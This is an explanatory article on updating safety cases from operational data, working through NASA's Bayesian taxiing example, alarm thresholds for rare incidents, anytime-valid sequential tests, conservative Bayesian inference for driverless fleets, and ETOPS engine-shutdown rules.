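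Denney and Pai's two updates also use inconsistent counts of obscured markings. To get Beta(30, 12), they treat all 10 operations as demands on the perception failover, 6 of them successful. To get Beta(14, 196), they assume that the markings were obscured in only 4 of those 10 operations. By their own reasoning, the failover is needed only when the markings are obscured. Either the markings were obscured in all 10 operations, or the failover was not needed in the other 6 and its successes there should not count.

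The table compares the two consistent ways of counting with the published one. The last column covers only the path from obscured markings to an overrun, with the other barriers unchanged.

| How the 10 operations are counted | Probability of obscured markings | Probability that the barrier fails | Risk relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before operations | 0.050 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
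| Published: 10 demands, 4 occurrences | 0.067 | 0.286 | 1.5 |
| 10 demands, 10 occurrences | 0.095 | 0.286 | 2.2 |
| 4 demands, 4 occurrences | 0.067 | 0.333 | 1.8 |

Both corrections make the increase larger. An operator could avoid the ambiguity by directly recording when the markings were obscured instead of inferring it from barrier failures.

More of the increase in risk, a ratio of 1.49, comes from the runway than from the relaxed barrier. In the published calculation, the probability of obscured markings rises by 33%, while the barrier's failure probability rises by 14%. If the markings were obscured 5% of the time, 4 or more occurrences in 10 independent operations would happen in about 1 of every 1,000 batches. The data contradict the assumption about the runway much more strongly than the claim about the barrier.

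In a real case, a likely explanation is that the operations weren't independent. If rain obscures the markings on one runway, the next few aircraft will have the same problem, so ten operations on one wet evening are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

### The trouble with old test results

Bayes' theorem is a sound way to combine these counts only if they all describe the same barrier, because the binomial model behind the calculation assumes that the barrier's integrity is constant. Engineers ran the 32 tests with the original setting, but the 10 operations took place after the operator had relaxed it.

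The 6 successes in 10 operations give an integrity of 0.60 for the new setting, but this estimate is very uncertain. Even if it were correct, the combined estimate would approach it slowly and would still be 0.65 after 64 operations at that success rate. UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to a configuration for a similar reason. An operator who has deliberately changed a barrier should give the old tests less weight, or start again from a weak prior and accept wider uncertainty.

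Herd and colleagues get a faster response in another way. Their method also combines the counts first, but it then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence that the indicator is in violation. For the same barrier, their formula gives a belief of 24/34, or 0.71, from the tests, and 30/44, or 0.68, after adding the 10 operations. Disbelief in the indicator is 4/12, so if the penalty moves one third of the remaining belief, belief in the claim falls to 0.45.

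They chose this because they think a violation needs a prompt reaction, while a period without violations is only weak evidence. The drawback is that 0.45 no longer estimates how often the barrier works, so engineers can't use it in the calculation for overruns. The penalty is also the same whether the 4 failures came from the relaxed setting or from chance. Herd and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and an operator could reasonably use the penalty to trigger an investigation and the Bayesian estimate to calculate risk.

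### Practical drift and the second barrier

Denney and Pai compare practical drift, the gradual relaxing of safeguards, to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier. The operators in their example want aircraft to spend less time on the runway and aren't trying to evade safety rules. Each change may seem harmless in good weather or on a wide runway, and when nothing goes wrong, the operators take the lack of accidents as confirmation that the changes are safe.

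In the second part of the example, the operator allows the aircraft to stray further from the centreline before anything intervenes, so emergency braking starts later than the original design specified. Denney and Pai estimate the revised integrity of emergency braking at about 0.96.

When emergency braking works only 96% of the time, the probability of an overrun rises from about 2.4 to about 24 in 100,000. This moves the risk to category 4C, a medium risk, which exceeds the accepted limit. Emergency braking is the last barrier, so every failure that the model assigns to it becomes an overrun. The tenfold increase therefore implies that its failure rate was originally only about 0.4%, compared with 4% now.

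The paper gives the risk ratio after this change as about 10, which is the increase over the estimate after the first relaxation. Denney and Pai define the ratio against the approved baseline, which gives 24/1.6, or about 15. An organisation that compares each new estimate with the previous one can accept a series of modest increases without noticing their total, which is how practical drift happens. The denominator therefore has to stay at the approved baseline until somebody formally approves a new one.

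However, their rule of counting failures against the original requirement may overstate the risk. If the aircraft brakes later than specified but still stops on the runway, the operator counts a barrier failure, and the risk model treats it as an overrun that could have happened. The late braking might have been adequate, but the original safety case contains no evidence that it was. The operator can either restore the old setting or produce that evidence and get the relaxed requirement approved.

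Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from changes in the operating environment, such as markings that wear away or a runway that floods more often. The same calculation can include both, but they need different repairs. If the barrier is responsible, the operator can restore its setting, but worn markings may need repainting. Operators can't tell the two apart from a single risk ratio, so they also need to look at the updated probability of each event and barrier.

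### Bringing the result back into the argument

Engineers must connect a new risk estimate to the claims in a safety case before it can revise the case. Denney and Pai propose an argument with the same structure as the bow-tie diagram. In it, the claim that the risk of an overrun is acceptable depends on claims that each barrier works as well as assumed and that each cause is as rare as assumed. Engineers use the indicators to test those lower claims, so they can tell which claim a revised integrity for the perception failover affects.

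Two mathematical mappings express the required match between a safety argument and its indicators. One extracts the indicators from an argument, and the other builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Going from indicators to an argument and back must return the same indicators, so every indicator must have a place in the argument. Going from an argument to indicators and back may lose detail, since much of the reasoning in a safety case is not numerical.

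This covers changes to metrics and thresholds, but not the replacement of a barrier. The omission is significant because replacing or redesigning a barrier is an obvious response to a serious violation.

### Limits the NASA researchers acknowledge

Denney and Pai call their binomial model a reasonable starting point that engineers need to recheck as data accumulate. The model requires independent trials with a constant probability of success, and tests that represent real operations. They chose the beta distribution partly because it makes the calculation easier.

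Their prototype also uses only the mean of each distribution in the risk model. For the perception failover, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 0.67 to 0.83 before the update and 0.65 to 0.78 after it. These ranges mostly overlap, but the tool would show only that the mean fell from 0.75 to 0.714. Ten operations are too few to justify a risk ratio as precise as 1.49. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full uncertainty through to the final risk estimate.

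They acknowledge that people may doubt any numerical method for events as rare as an overrun, and the 2023 presentation describes the purpose of the risk model as "insight, not numbers". They regard the risk ratio as a step towards answering that doubt. A ratio cancels an error that multiplies the baseline and the new estimate by the same factor. If both are three times too high, their ratio is still correct. But it can't correct for an accident path that the diagram omits, or for barriers that can fail together but are modelled as independent.

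The example covers only one set of taxiing conditions. To estimate the risk across all operations, engineers would have to combine every scenario in the proper proportions, which Denney and Pai leave for later work. Their own illustrative figures show how easily this can go wrong. They suggest a target of at most 1 overrun per million taxi operations and suppose that 10% of operations take place under the example's conditions. The baseline risk in those conditions is 1.6 in 100,000, so this scenario alone would contribute 1.6 overruns per million operations, which exceeds the target.

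The 2024 paper mainly addresses one of its three goals for dynamic assurance, which is measuring a change in risk. It largely leaves the other two to future work: deciding which safeguards an operator can safely relax, and deciding what to change in the system and its safety case.

### Collaborative robots

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases were still scarce a decade after the 2015 proposal. Cobots, or collaborative robots, share a workspace with people, often without a fence between them. Buysse and colleagues use the safety standards for these robots to decide what the safety case should contain, then derive indicators from that safety case.

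They ask whether a dynamic safety case can be monitored, assessed and updated, and explore these conditions for robots that limit their force, limit their speed, or let a person guide them by hand. Separating the conditions is useful because a claim can meet one and fail another.

A safety case may claim that a robot never presses on a person hard enough to injure them. If the robot has force sensors, engineers can monitor the force of each contact. Assessing the claim is harder, because the same force may be harmless against a forearm and dangerous against a face, and the sensors may not show which part of the body the robot touched. A speed limit is easier to assess, because engineers can compare the measured speed directly with the limit. When a person guides the robot by hand, part of the safety argument may depend on what the person does, which the robot's sensors might not record.

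The taxiing example has the same weakness. The claim that markings are obscured only 5% of the time is central to the risk estimate, but the operator infers occurrences of obscured markings from barrier failures. The claim could in principle be checked, because 5% is a clear number, but the operator in the example doesn't monitor it properly.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume of operational evidence, the computation needed to revise an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards and tools as practical difficulties in updating a safety case. Dividing the safety case into connected modules, as *Design-time Specification of DMSC* proposes, could limit how much engineers have to review after each change, but only if the links between modules include shared assumptions. For example, if two modules both assume a dry floor, engineers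 need to review them together when the floor is wet.

Buysse and colleagues also propose a digital twin, a simulation of the robot that engineers update with data from the real one. They expect it to reduce uncertainty and cover situations that rarely occur in operation. A factory might record only a few unexpected contacts in a year, while a simulation could vary the robot's speed and the person's position thousands of times. Engineers still need the real contacts to check whether the simulation predicts the right force.

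## How can a threshold separate a real change from chance?

In the taxiing example, the indicator would be in violation nearly half the time even if the barrier were exactly as good as its tests suggested. Every threshold on a count of rare events has some version of this problem, because the count varies by chance even when the underlying rate stays the same. An engineer can choose a threshold that rarely raises a false alarm or one that rarely misses a real change, but a threshold that does both needs more data.

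### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose the safety case for a driverless fleet claims that its cars have at most 1 serious incident per 100 million km. Call this rate the budget. If the fleet has driven 200 million km and its true rate equals the budget, the expected number of incidents is 2, but the actual number could easily be 0 or 4. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* incidents when *m* are expected is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!.

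If 2 incidents are expected in a period, the probability of 3 or more is 32%. A safety team that raises an alarm at 3, the first whole number above the budget, would therefore raise one in about a third of such periods even though nothing had changed. Under Koopman and Kane's definition, 3 incidents would make the claim false, but the claim is about the underlying rate, and 3 incidents are weak evidence about it.

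Raising the threshold to 6 cuts the probability of a false alarm to 1.7% but makes a real change easier to miss. If the incident rate has tripled, the expected number of incidents is 6, and there is a 45% probability of seeing 5 or fewer, which is below the threshold.

| Alarm at | False alarm, rate at the budget | Doubled rate missed | Tripled rate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 32% | 24% | 6% |
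| 4 | 14% | 43% | 15% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% | 29% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 79% | 45% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 89% | 61% |

More driving makes both false alarms and missed changes rarer. After a billion km, with 10 incidents expected, an alarm set at 18 incidents would go off 1.4% of the time if the rate had not changed, and would miss a tripled rate less than 1% of the time. By then, though, a fleet with a tripled rate would have had about 30 incidents, 20 more than the budget allows.

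Leading indicators can shorten the wait. If near misses are 100 times as common as incidents, the fleet should have 2 near misses in its first 2 million km, and the whole table applies at that point. This works only if near misses rise and fall with incidents, which requires separate evidence.

### NASA's count rule, and what the alarm is for

In their 2023 presentation, Denney and colleagues revise an estimate only when a count exceeds its expected value. For the fleet, 3 incidents would trigger a revision, so the false alarm rate is again 32%. The rate rises with more driving, to 42% when 10 incidents are expected and 47% when 100 are expected. A longer period helps such a rule detect real changes, but it also pushes the false alarm rate toward one half.

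That is tolerable if the only response is to recalculate an estimate, which takes an engineer some time. But the rule also recalculates the next threshold from the revised estimate. Suppose the estimate comes from 2 incidents in 200 million km, and the next 200 million km bring 4. The revised rate is 6 incidents in 400 million km, which puts the next threshold at 3, so a further revision takes 4 incidents where 3 would have been enough before. A sound fleet has a 14% chance of 4 or more incidents. One unlucky period can therefore raise the threshold, and nothing lowers it again because good periods never trigger a revision. The operator should keep the budget in the safety case fixed when the estimate changes.

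Suspending the fleet at 3 incidents would be much harder to defend. Suppose the true rate triples in 1 period out of 10 and otherwise equals the budget. A threshold of 3 detects 94% of the tripled rates, but only 24% of its alarms are real. A threshold of 6 detects 55%, and 79% of its alarms are real. The low threshold suits a response that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, such as reading the incident reports and checking the sensor logs. Denney and colleagues reserve ceasing operation for cases where the revised risk exceeds the target level of safety.

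The strength of evidence needed to justify a suspension depends on what is at stake. With a 24% chance that the alarm is real, suspending is worthwhile only if continuing at a tripled rate would do at least three times as much damage as a needless suspension. That may well be true if the events are deaths, but it is not if they are dented bumpers.

An operator can also use both thresholds in sequence. In *Sequential tests for monitoring methods to detect elevated incidence*, a simulation study of disease monitoring, a first screen picks out districts with unusually many cases, and only those districts undergo a stricter test as new cases arrive. Similarly, *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes its monthly comparison with historical rates as a rapid screening method, because it has limited control over other causes of a difference.

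The usefulness of this kind of screen depends on how well people investigate the signals it detects. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 vaccine surveillance studies, found that only a third included a robust evaluation of the signals they detected.

### Alert levels in aviation

Airlines and aviation regulators often derive the threshold from past performance. *Alert levels calculation*, guidance from the United Nations' civil aviation agency (ICAO), averages an indicator over the preceding period and sets three alert levels at 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above that average. In its worked example, the annual rates are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

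Tanzania's civil aviation authority (TCAA) lists the same formula for indicators such as a fleet's monthly rate of serious incidents, with the levels reset every year or two. Anyone with a spreadsheet can apply the method, and it requires no model of accidents or agreement about acceptable risk.

For the driverless fleet, a Poisson count with an average of 2 has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average are therefore 3.4, 4.8 and 6.2, which are first exceeded at 4, 5 and 7 incidents. The false alarm rates are 14%, 5% and 0.5%. If the counts followed a normal distribution, the rate for the highest level would be only 0.13%, so a threshold of three standard deviations gives less protection against false alarms when events are rare.

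A bigger weakness is that the baseline comes from past performance, even if that performance was poor. If the fleet has averaged 4 incidents per 200 million km, twice its budget, the standard deviation is 2 and the highest alert level is 10 incidents, five times the budget. The fleet could then exceed its budget year after year without an alarm. An erratic record also raises the alert level. An airline with annual rates of 5, 1, 5 and 1 has the same average as the one in ICAO's example, but its highest alert level is 9 instead of 4.5.

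Resetting the levels can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the airline in ICAO's example has a rate of 4.4 in the next year, just under its highest alert level. If it recalculates the levels from the latest four years, the highest rises to 5.6, and another bad year is less likely to exceed it. Alert levels of this kind detect changes in performance, so judging whether performance is acceptable requires a separate limit taken from the safety case.

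*Safety Performance Indicators* (Jackman, 2018) reports that the Flight Safety Foundation found wide variation in how the industry defines and uses indicators and targets, and a need for guidance on alert thresholds. The foundation also advised against setting a target of zero for every unwanted event because it considered such targets neither sustainable nor useful for improving safety.

A baseline can become misleading when data collection changes, even if the system stays the same. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors medical records. The team tested its method on an old whooping cough vaccine that earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its replacement. In the new data, the old vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had shifted over the years, most likely because the sites had become better at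 collecting data. A car manufacturer that improves its incident reporting could get a false alarm for the same reason.

Running the old and new versions side by side avoids much of this. Software companies do so in a "canary test", giving a new release to a small, randomly chosen group of users while a comparison group keeps the old one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a statistical test that compares the two groups' counts of events such as errors. The test allows the background rate to vary over time, because both groups experience the same variation.

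A fleet operator could test an update by installing it in half of its cars, but if incidents are rare, it would take a long time to detect an effect. If both halves drive the same distance and the update has no effect, each incident is equally likely to happen in either half. Even if every incident involved an updated car, it would take 5 incidents to reach significance at the 5% level, since the probability of all 5 involving updated cars by chance is 1 in 32.

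### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The percentages so far apply to a safety team that checks the count once, after 200 million km. In practice the team would check it every week, or after every incident, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose the team runs a test after every incident and raises an alarm if, at the budgeted rate, the probability of at least that many incidents over the distance so far is at most 5%. One incident in the first 5 million km would trigger an alarm, as would two in the first 36 million km or three in the first 82 million km. A fleet operating exactly at the budgeted rate would then have about a 14% chance of a false alarm before it reached 200 million km, even though each test has at most a 5% chance. If the team never stopped checking, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

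Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary tests at Netflix. The company's existing system used tests that are valid only if run once. Developers ran them repeatedly, with good reason, because they wanted to stop a bad release early instead of leaving customers with it until a fixed end date. However, the repeated tests produced false alerts, which take up engineers' time and delay good releases.

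Drug and vaccine researchers often correct for repeated checks in advance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains a common method, MaxSPRT, in which researchers decide how many times they will check the data and how much they expect to have at each check. From this plan, they calculate a stricter critical value that keeps the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied this method to monthly data. The method works well for a planned study, but a fleet operator may not know in advance how often it will want to check its data.

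### A test that is valid at any time

Another kind of test remains valid however often the team looks and whenever it decides to stop. A simple version compares two explanations of the record: that the incident rate equals the budget, and that it is three times the budget. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first. With *k* incidents observed and *m* expected under the budget, the Poisson formula gives

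(e^(−3*m*) × (3*m*)^*k*) / (e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k*) = 3^*k* × e^(−2*m*).

The ratio starts at 1. Each incident triples it, and each 100 million km of driving multiplies it by e^(−2), or about 0.14. If the true rate equals the budget, its expected value stays at 1.

The team raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. Ramdas and colleagues explain this threshold with a bet. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays at fair odds still has 1 unit on average at any later time. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average would be higher than 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole test.

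After 200 million km, 6 incidents give a ratio of 729 × e^(−4), or about 13, and 7 incidents give about 40. The alarm therefore requires 7 incidents, while a single 5% test requires 6. The next table gives the greatest distance at which each number of incidents would raise an alarm.

| Incidents | Single 5% test | Test valid at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 million km | 15 million km |
| 4 | 137 million km | 70 million km |
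| 5 | 197 million km | 125 million km |
| 6 | 261 million km | 180 million km |
| 7 | 329 million km | 235 million km |

If the rate has tripled from the start, the new test will raise an alarm after 230 to 320 million km on average. One extra incident at 200 million km seems a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of being able to check every day.

The choice of 3 in the formula affects how well the test detects smaller increases. If the true rate is only twice the budget, the ratio grows so slowly that an alarm would take more than 1.5 billion km on average. Below about 1.8 times the budget, the ratio tends to shrink, and the alarm may never come. To remedy this, Ramdas and colleagues describe dividing the initial stake among several alternatives. For example, the team could average the ratio for a doubled rate, 2^*k* × e^(−*m*), with the ratio for a tripled rate. After 200 million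 km, this combined test also raises an alarm at 7 incidents, and it would detect a doubled rate much sooner than the original test.

After a long good record, the test is slow to detect a change. After a billion km with the expected 10 incidents, the ratio is about 0.0001. If the rate then tripled, the fleet would drive an average of over 900 million km more before the alarm. The team can restart the test at 1 with every software release, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 releases a year, that could mean one false alarm a year.

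The guarantee also depends on stable records and independent incidents. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that data from earlier checks will not change. Incident records do change, because a report may arrive months late or an investigator may decide that an incident did not meet the definition. If the team removes one of the 7 incidents after the alarm, the ratio drops from 40 to 13, below the threshold. If one storm causes three incidents in a night, they are not independent, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

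### What a record without incidents shows

The test above can detect a problem but can't confirm that there isn't one. For software releases, Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. A fleet allowed 1 incident per 100 million km would take a very long time to reach that point.

A fleet with incidents at exactly the budgeted rate has a 14% chance (e^(−2)) of driving 200 million km without one, so a clean record of that length is encouraging but could still be due to chance. The probability falls to 5% at 300 million km. If one incident occurs, the fleet has to drive about 474 million km before the probability of having so few falls to 5%, and if two occur, about 630 million km.

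A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would take more than four years to cover 300 million km. It would also need a true incident rate well below its budget to have a good chance of passing. The chance of covering that distance without an incident is 22% if the true rate is half the budget, and 74% if it is a tenth.

RAND, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States.

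In December 2025, engineers on a system safety mailing list discussed whether such figures are still meaningful. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, listed reasons to doubt that a clean record shows acceptable safety. Every software update or change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience. With weekly updates, the fleet of 1,000 cars would drive only 1.4 million km on each version, less than 0.5% of the distance needed.

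He also argued that the rate for human drivers varies widely and that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable one. For instance, a company could compare its cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. The choice matters because doubling the permitted rate halves the required distance, to 150 million km.

His last objection applies even if the estimate of the rate is perfect. A fleet could meet its overall budget while moving risk from passengers to pedestrians, or while driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person, and neither can be detected from a single count of incidents.

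In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same discussion, Strigini (2025) agreed that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and its environment stay the same. He defended the calculation as a check on the best possible case. If the distance driven is too short to support a claim even when every kilometre counts as relevant, the claim is overoptimistic. He wrote that people still make such claims.

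The two positions are compatible. The 300 million km figure is a good reason to reject a claim based on 50 million km, and Koopman's objections don't change that. They weaken the case for using the figure as proof of safety, and reaching it does not establish that the current version of the car is safe. Strigini added that nobody puts a car on the road with no other evidence for its safety, so the practical issue is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

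### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate that addition. An ordinary Bayesian update, like the one for the taxiing aircraft, starts from a complete prior distribution. When the data contain few or no incidents, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which engineers often choose for mathematical convenience. Denney and Pai say they have not yet explored the conservative method.

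Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only two inputs from the assessor: a confidence θ that the true failure rate meets a demanding engineering goal, and a lower limit on that rate that no real car could beat. Of all the prior distributions that fit these inputs, their method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. It still assumes a constant failure rate and independent events.

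In the fleet example, suppose the engineering goal is one hundredth of the budget. For a record without incidents, the worst prior puts weight θ exactly at the goal and the remaining weight just above the budget. The odds that the fleet meets its budget are then

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.99*m*).

For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1.

| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Distance without incidents for 95% confidence |
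|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million km |
| 50% | 297 million km |
| 90% | 75 million km |

Zhao and colleagues find that the number of miles needed in RAND's problem also depends on prior confidence. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough to show that they are at least as safe, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

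The short distance in the last row is somewhat suspect, because most of the final confidence was there before any driving. A fleet exactly at its budget would drive 75 million km without an incident 47% of the time, so such a record only raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The method makes the dependence on the initial 90% visible, but it can't show that the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on verification of simple backup systems, simulations, and how often similar systems with similar evidence proved sound.

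A single incident raises the required distance from 75 million to about 1.46 billion km if the lower limit is one millionth of the budget. That is three times the distance the ordinary calculation gives after one incident. The increase is large because the worst prior then puts the 90% at the lower limit, where an incident is almost impossible, so the incident is strong evidence that the goal has not been met. The result is pessimistic partly because the assessor has stated so little. An assessor who can justify a belief about rates between the goal and the budget can add it, which makes the result less pessimistic.

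Zhao and colleagues warn that the most conservative prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, is not the most conservative for another, such as the expected failure rate. Using the wrong one gives results that are too optimistic.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed, and not how, a reliability claim can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. Sorting the failures is also difficult, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary.

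### Carrying evidence across a change

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates by adding a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If φ is 100%, the whole record carries over and the new version needs no miles of its own to support the claim. It needs about 19 million if φ is 99% and about 170 million if φ is 80%.

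The last figure is more than the old version initially needed, because the old version's assessment began with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the new version's begins only with the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who can justify direct confidence in the new version should state that as well.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) do this for a change of season. They criticise the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In their numerical example, the car moves from winter to summer driving and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They set φ at 90%. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios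 would. Further winter scenarios add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the comparison between seasons holds.

The weather figures support the belief that summer is no worse, but they don't determine whether φ should be 90%, 80% or 99%. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, choosing 99% instead of 80% made a difference of about 150 million miles. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the car itself doesn't change and leave software updates within their new framework to future work.

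Frequent updates make φ harder to sustain. If a developer is 99% confident that each weekly update makes the car no worse, and the updates are independent, its confidence that none of a year's 52 updates made the car worse is only 59%. The probability that the current version is at least as good as last year's could be higher, because some updates may have made the car safer. To estimate that probability, the developer would have to compare the two versions directly, using events that happen often enough to count.

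## What should happen when a threshold is crossed?

An operator usually has to respond to a violation before the data can show whether the system has really become less safe. The response can range from reading the incident reports to taking every vehicle off the road, and a safety case should state in advance which violations lead to which response.

### The range of responses

Ratiu and colleagues divide the responses to a violation into changes to the safety case and its indicators, changes to how the fleet operates, and changes to the system itself, such as new software or training data. The table adds rollback and orders the options by how much they interfere with operation, using the driverless fleet as the example.

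| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Investigate | Read the incident reports and check the sensor logs |
| Revise the argument | Replace an assumed failure rate with the measured one, or add an indicator for a new hazard |
| Tighten margins | Lower the cars' speed or service their sensors more often |
| Restrict use | Keep the cars out of certain streets or weather |
| Roll back | Reinstall the previous software |
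| Suspend | Ground the fleet |

Revising the argument is enough by itself only if the claims further up the tree still hold with the new number. An operator may be tempted to stop there even when they don't, because revision takes little effort. In the reactor example, engineers could restate the 2.7-second claim as 2.9 seconds because the claim above it allows 5. But if a car's sensors miss so many pedestrians that the claim about the whole vehicle no longer follows, something about the cars or their use has to change.

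Ratiu and colleagues want the restriction to match the increase in risk. The options range from lowering the speed, to setting geofences (virtual boundaries that the cars may not cross), to grounding the fleet in an extreme case. If violations continue under a restriction, they want the operator to tighten it immediately. Engineers should check for this using violations per kilometre, because a fleet that drives half as far will have about half as many violations even if each kilometre is no safer.

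### What delay costs

Suppose a fleet drives 5 million km a day and its incident rate has risen from the budgeted 1 per 100 million km to 3. If the operator takes 30 days to collect the data, find the cause and install a repair, the fleet drives another 150 million km and has an average of 4.5 more incidents. At the budgeted rate it would have had 1.5, so the delay accounts for 3 extra incidents.

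The operator can avoid some of these incidents before it knows the cause. If it halves its driving after 3 days, it can expect about 2.5 incidents over the 30 days instead of 4.5. But the passengers it turns away will travel some other way, which has its own risks.

The same delay leads to fewer incidents in a smaller fleet. The fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier examples covers 6 million km in 30 days and would have about 0.2 incidents at the tripled rate. One way to treat both fleets alike is to set the deadline in kilometres. A limit of 20 million km would give the small fleet 100 days and the large one 4 days.

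### NASA's decision table

In the 2023 presentation by Denney and colleagues, the response depends mainly on whether the estimated risk of an accident exceeds the target level of safety, which is the highest accepted probability of a given harm per unit of exposure. Both above and below that target, the response also depends on which part of the risk model has changed.

| What the data show | Risk has risen but is below the target | Risk has risen above the target |
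|---|---|---|
| Neither causes nor barrier failures are more frequent | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe; cease operation |
| Both are more frequent | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Cease operation; reassess, and add safeguards or redesign |
| Some barriers fail more often, causes are unchanged | Improve the weak barriers and reallocate the safety targets | Cease operation; reassess, and add safeguards or redesign |
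| Only causes are more frequent | Improve the barriers or accept the risk | Reassess, and add safeguards or redesign |

The first row can occur if the operator also counts accidents directly and finds more of them than the risk model predicts. The model can't produce a higher result itself, because its inputs have stayed the same or improved. It has probably omitted a way for accidents to happen.

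Unlike the other rows, the last one has no instruction for the operator to cease operation when the risk exceeds the target. The presentation gives no reason for the difference, and it is hard to think of one, because an overrun is just as harmful whether the cause is a worn runway marking or a weak barrier.

In the example of the aircraft that taxis itself, the response depends on which criterion the operator applies. Denney and Pai suggested that the risk might be acceptable because it stayed in the same category of their matrix after the operator relaxed the first barrier. But the risk from this scenario alone would exceed the target they suggested for all taxi operations. Under the table, the operator would have to cease operation, because obscured markings and barrier failures had both become more frequent. An operator with two such criteria could choose the more convenient one after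 the violation.

The option to accept the risk is another weakness, because it allows practical drift. An operator whose risk starts at one tenth of the target could let it grow almost tenfold without leaving the lenient half of the table. A second limit, on the risk ratio, would prevent this.

### Engine shutdowns on long overwater flights

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. American rules therefore kept such aircraft on routes within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the first exceptions in 1977 and extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Airlines need FAA approval for flights beyond the 60-minute limit, which they call ETOPS, for extended operations.

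The current rule for airlines, section 121.374 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is titled *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. Its thresholds depend on how far from an airport the airline may fly:

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
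| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 | 33,000 engine-hours |
| Longer | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |

The stricter limits for longer diversions make sense because the remaining engine has to run for longer. If engine failures are independent, a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours gives a 1 in 10,000 probability that the remaining engine stops during a 2-hour diversion. A rate of 0.03 gives about the same probability for a 3-hour diversion.

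The airline calculates its rate as a 12-month rolling average over all engines of that type in its ETOPS-approved fleet. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the airline must comprehensively review its operations for systemic errors and for causes that could affect several engines. Within 30 days, it must send the FAA a report on the investigation and any necessary corrective action.

Whatever the rate, the airline must also report every unplanned engine shutdown within 96 hours, investigate it and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. According to the FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 120-42B* (2008), the airline's procedures should also keep an aircraft off ETOPS flights after a shutdown until the airline has taken appropriate corrective action. A shutdown therefore restricts the individual aircraft almost automatically, while a fleet rate above the threshold only triggers a review.

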